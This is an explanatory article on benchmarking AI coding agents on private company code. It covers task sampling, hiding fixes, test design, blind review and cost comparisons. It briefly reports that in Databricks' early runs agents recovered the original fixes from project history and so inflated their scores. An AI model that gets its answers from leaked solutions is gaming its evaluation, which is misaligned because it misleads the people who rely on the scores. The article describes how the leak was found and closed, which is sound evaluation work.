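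Company records also have gaps. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 132 tasks at Meta, built from requests that developers had typed into a coding assistant. It includes only sessions in which one request led to a change that the developer merged, so tasks that the assistant failed are mostly missing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues) describes a benchmark that excludes changes written entirely by AI. As agents take over more routine work, the remaining human-written changes may increasingly be the ones that engineers didn't trust to an agent.

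To spot a skewed sample, the team can compare it with the full record of merged changes by size, language and type of work.

### Restore the old code and hide the fix

For each task, the team writes a request that describes the problem but not the solution, restores the code from before the fix, and removes the fix from the project history. Databricks forgot the last step in its early runs. Some scores looked suspiciously high, and the company found in the logs that agents could recover the original fix from the history. It then cut each working copy off from the repository during the run.

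Closing the network may not be enough if the agent needs internal tools. At Meta, some requests gave the number of the finished change, which an agent could have looked up in the company's version-control system, so Jha and colleagues removed those requests.

In a very large codebase, restoring an old version may be impossible because compilers and search indexes expire within weeks or months. Meta instead takes the current code and reverses only the change that solved the task. This works until later changes conflict with the reversal, so the benchmark keeps losing old tasks and needs new ones.

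The agent also has to be able to build the code. Microsoft began using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the main repository of its .NET platform in May 2025, without build instructions and with a firewall that blocked packages the build needs. Developers merged 38% of the agent's finished pull requests from before the first fixes to this setup, and 69% of those from afterwards. Better models and better choice of tasks probably account for some of the rise. If the same build error appears in the logs on task after task, the team should fix the environment and restart the trial.

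### Write tests that accept any correct solution

Tests from a team's own history can be as unfair as those in a public benchmark. One of Databricks' tests required an exact string, so engineers rewrote it to check the program's behaviour.

Tests can also be too lenient. Fullscript, like SWE-bench, required each coding task to have a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes after the patch. Jha and colleagues found that an unrelated test can qualify by accident if a server fault makes it fail on the old code, because it will then pass on the next run even with an empty patch. They therefore ran each test three times on the old code and kept it only if the third run failed.

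Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked their grader more thoroughly in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*. They collected 43 large tasks from production work at Alibaba and used a language model to judge patches against 750 criteria that experts had reviewed. Then they gave the grader patches that should fail. Empty patches, unrelated edits and patches from other tasks received no credit. Patches with the expected names but no working code received partial credit on only three criteria. The patches that developers had originally accepted scored 98 out of 100 on average, and experts confirmed that the lost points reflected real omissions.

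An engineer who hasn't seen the original fix can write a second solution to check whether a test is too strict, which deliberately bad patches won't reveal. The team should also read any test that both systems fail with sensible-looking patches.

For large tasks, the pass mark matters as much as the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 78% of the available credit on Alibaba's tasks but completed only 6 of the 43. A team that counts only finished tasks would see little benefit, even though taking over a nearly finished patch might save an engineer hours.

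### Fix the budgets and run both systems on every task

The team should set generous time and money limits in advance. If a limit still cuts off many attempts, it was too low. Both systems should attempt every task in the same period, with closed networks and clean grading.

The agents should also run the way developers would run them. At Meta, files of notes about the codebase raised a basic scaffold's solve rate by 6.4 points but didn't help a better-equipped one. A trial without the notes would have understated only the basic scaffold's solve rate.

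With one attempt per task, luck can heavily affect the results. Fullscript ran the same Claude Sonnet model in Claude Code and in Pi, and Pi solved 22 of the 36 tasks to Claude Code's 18. But their results differed on only six tasks, of which Pi solved five. Two equally good scaffolds would split six tasks at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Meta made three attempts per task with each of five models, and the top three finished within about one percentage point of each other. Jha and colleagues sensibly reported tiers instead of a ranking.

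### Hide the source of each patch from reviewers

A reviewer who knows which patch came from the expensive agent may judge it more generously or more harshly, so the team should put all patches in the same format, remove any signatures and leftover files, and show them in random order. Including the original human patches, unlabelled, shows how strict the reviewers are.

METR's study had maintainers review patches in rounds, with each issue appearing at most once per round. It found no sign that seeing an issue again made reviewers harsher or kinder, but METR warns that they may still have recognised an AI's style or remembered the original fix. Memory is a bigger concern for a company, because its reviewers may have written the original fix, so it should assign each task to someone who didn't work on it. Afterwards, it can check whether the review was blind by asking reviewers to guess where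 each patch came from and seeing whether they are usually right.

Replacing the reviewers with language models creates other problems. Databricks refused to use them to judge correctness because it had found that they reward "sounding right over being right". Fullscript used an Anthropic model to judge written answers, and acknowledges that this may have favoured Anthropic's models.

### Record money, waiting time and review time separately

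Besides the bill, the team should record waiting time, from the request to the finished patch, and review time, the time someone spends reading, testing and correcting the patch. An agent that does better on one measure can do worse on another. In Fullscript's comparison, Pi cost about a third less than Claude Code but took 6 minutes 38 seconds per task, compared with 4 minutes 1 second for Claude Code.

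Start and finish times are a poor measure of review time. Some developers in METR's experiment worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If the recorded hours add up to more than the working day, the team has probably counted waiting as work.

The share of pull requests that get merged is an even worse measure. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

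The users had already merged about 93% of their pull requests before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement, so this may not mean that the stronger model made little difference to everyday work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged their own work 95% of the time. A merge therefore showed mainly that the author was satisfied, and it did not measure how much effort the patch had taken to correct.

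### What Databricks found

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, published its benchmark in July 2026. Its engineers had been using the most expensive models by default, although about a quarter of the work they gave agents was simple and about 60% was of medium difficulty. The company wanted to know whether cheaper models would be good enough.

Gaba and colleagues chose recent changes confined to a few modules and accompanied by good tests. The tasks covered several languages and ranged from backend services to web pages and build settings. People checked every task. When an agent signaled that it had finished, the researchers added the hidden tests and ran every test group that depended on the files in the original change.

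Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the tasks at $1.94 each. Claude Sonnet 5 passed only 81% and cost more ($2.09 per task) because it used 1.9 times as many tokens, though its tokens are much cheaper. GLM 5.2, an open model, cost $1.28 per task and was "statistically tied" with Opus. Running the same model in Pi instead of its vendor's scaffold didn't change quality, but in some cases the cost differed by more than a factor of two.

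Databricks didn't publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts or any confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the six-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is due to chance. The comparison also included only agents, so it can help a company choose between them but doesn't show whether an agent is better than a single answer or a fixed pipeline.

Databricks also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need a mix of models and scaffolds. The article promotes two of its products, Unity AI Gateway, which manages access to many models, and Omnigent, which switches between scaffolds. Databricks later launched Smart Routing, which uses a small model to judge each task's difficulty and then chooses a model for it. Mathur, Zhou and colleagues report in *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway* that it outperformed every individual model on internal work, at 65% of Opus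 5's cost per task. Unlike a cascade, a router chooses before any model has tried the task, so it doesn't need a checker, but it can choose the wrong model.

Outsiders can't rerun a test on private code. Still, Fullscript has no obvious stake in the result, and it too found Pi cheaper than Claude Code. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark tasks are complete, self-contained requests, whereas developers often start with a symptom or a rough intention. Most private trials share this weakness. A team could test its effect by including some requests exactly as people first typed them.

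### How much time people spend on agents' patches

An engineer on Microsoft's .NET team opened nine pull requests from a phone during a flight, and estimated that changes of that complexity take at least 30 to 60 minutes each to review. The nine pull requests therefore created 5 to 9 hours of work for colleagues. Simpler fixes took the same engineer 5 or 10 minutes.

People also had to correct much of the agent's work. They directly edited 52% of the 535 agent pull requests that the team merged over ten months. Only about 10% of merged human pull requests included changes by someone other than the author. The median agent pull request received 10 comments, compared with 7 for a human one. The team gave agents different work from people, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the agent. The extra attention may have helped, because the team later reversed only 0.6% of the agent's merged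 changes, about the same rate as for everyone else's.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests spend less time in review and attract fewer comments. Often the only person who examines them is the person who requested the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in popular repositories, 59% of agents' pull requests with any recorded review had been reviewed only by other agents. Reviews may therefore be short because they are superficial.

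Some widely quoted figures measure delay instead of effort. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), as cited by the vendor Larridin, found that agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to start at the 75th percentile, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted ones. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams adopted more AI, a figure from Faros, which sells software for tracking such metrics. A pull request can sit untouched for most of that time, so neither figure can be used directly in a cost calculation.

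Errors that get past review also create work, and the amount varies by product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reversed 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, 11.5% from people and 14.5% from Devin. These agents are now old, and they may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so a team is better off timing its own reviewers and tracking its own reversals than relying on these figures.

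### Finishing the 100-task example

In the invented example, the baseline solved 50 of 100 tasks at $0.40 per attempt and the agent solved 62 at $3.00. Suppose that engineers cost $60 an hour, that each review takes 25 minutes ($25) and always catches a wrong patch, and that an engineer then does each unsolved task in two and a half hours ($150).

| Policy | Tokens | Review | Engineer | Total per task | Total with a $15 fallback |
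|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | $0.40 | $25.00 | $75.00 | $100.40 | $32.90 |
| Agent only | $3.00 | $25.00 | $57.00 | $85.00 | $33.70 |
| Cascade, automatic tests catch every failure | $1.90 | $25.00 | $51.00 | $77.90 | $32.00 |
| Cascade, a person reviews both patches | $1.90 | $37.50 | $51.00 | $90.40 | $44.50 |

The expected cost of a task is the price of the attempt, plus the review, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the fallback cost (what it costs when an engineer has to do the task). The agent is therefore cheaper than the baseline when

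extra cost of attempt and review < extra share of tasks solved × fallback cost

Here the reviews cost the same, so the agent's extra cost is $2.60 per task. It solves 12 more tasks per hundred, so each additional solved task costs $2.60 / 0.12, or $21.67. The agent pays for itself if the fallback costs more than that. It therefore easily beats the baseline when the fallback costs $150, but not when it costs $15.

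Whether the cascade costs less than the agent alone depends on who checks the baseline's patches. The cascade saves $1.10 in tokens and $6.00 in engineering time per task. But if a person has to check the patches, the 50 tasks that go on to the agent each need a second review, which adds an average of $12.50 per task. In that case, the cascade would cost less only if a review cost under $14.20.

The team should also compare each system with using no AI. If having an engineer do the task (the fallback) costs $15, every policy in the table costs more than that, because the review alone costs $25. The agent is worth using only if the fallback costs more than about $45, and the baseline only if the fallback costs more than about $51. At this review price, the baseline on its own is never the best choice.

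That depends on the review price, though, and a 15-minute change probably doesn't take 25 minutes to review. If the review cost $5, the baseline would cost $12.90 per task, the agent $13.70 and the engineer $15. A team should measure review and fallback costs on the same kinds of task, since an average over all its work could hide cases like this.

With a $150 fallback, the agent saves $15.40 per task over the baseline. Its 12-point lead has a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points, so the saving could be from about $3 to $28. The saving would disappear if the agent's patches took 15 minutes longer to review than the baseline's, which could easily happen if the patches were longer.

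By the same rule, a tie in a trial is weak evidence for the cheaper model when an engineer's time costs much more than tokens. Fullscript writes that cost decides when quality is tied, but a trial can end in a tie because it was too small to detect a difference that matters. In Databricks' trial, Opus 4.8 cost only 66 cents more per task than GLM 5.2. With a $150 fallback, Opus would be worth the extra cost if it solved one more task in every 227, a lead far too small for most private trials to detect. A team that can't afford a bigger trial might do better to compare review times, since a difference of a few minutes per patch would matter more than the token bill.

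### When to repeat the trial

Mathur and colleagues counted 33 new models in 2026 by the time they launched Smart Routing, so no team can test everything. A change in price alone doesn't require new runs, because the team can recalculate the result from saved token counts. If the price of the example's agent doubled to $6.00, the break-even fallback cost would rise to $46.67, so the agent would still beat the baseline with a fallback cost of $150.

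A new model, scaffold or default effort setting requires new runs of both the baseline and the agent. The cheaper system may have improved more, and an upgrade to the expensive one may not be worth buying. Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* that the payments company Stripe declined to offer its developers Claude Opus 4.7 because it cost more than Opus 4.6 without being meaningfully better. Databricks saw a similar rise in cost when it compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8.

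The team should also repeat the trial when its work changes, such as when it adopts a new language or starts giving agents larger jobs. Even without such a change, a result more than a few months old probably describes systems that developers no longer use. Each repeat should include recent tasks, especially if the code is public. Keeping some old tasks and rerunning the old baseline on them helps show whether a change in scores comes from the systems or the new tasks.
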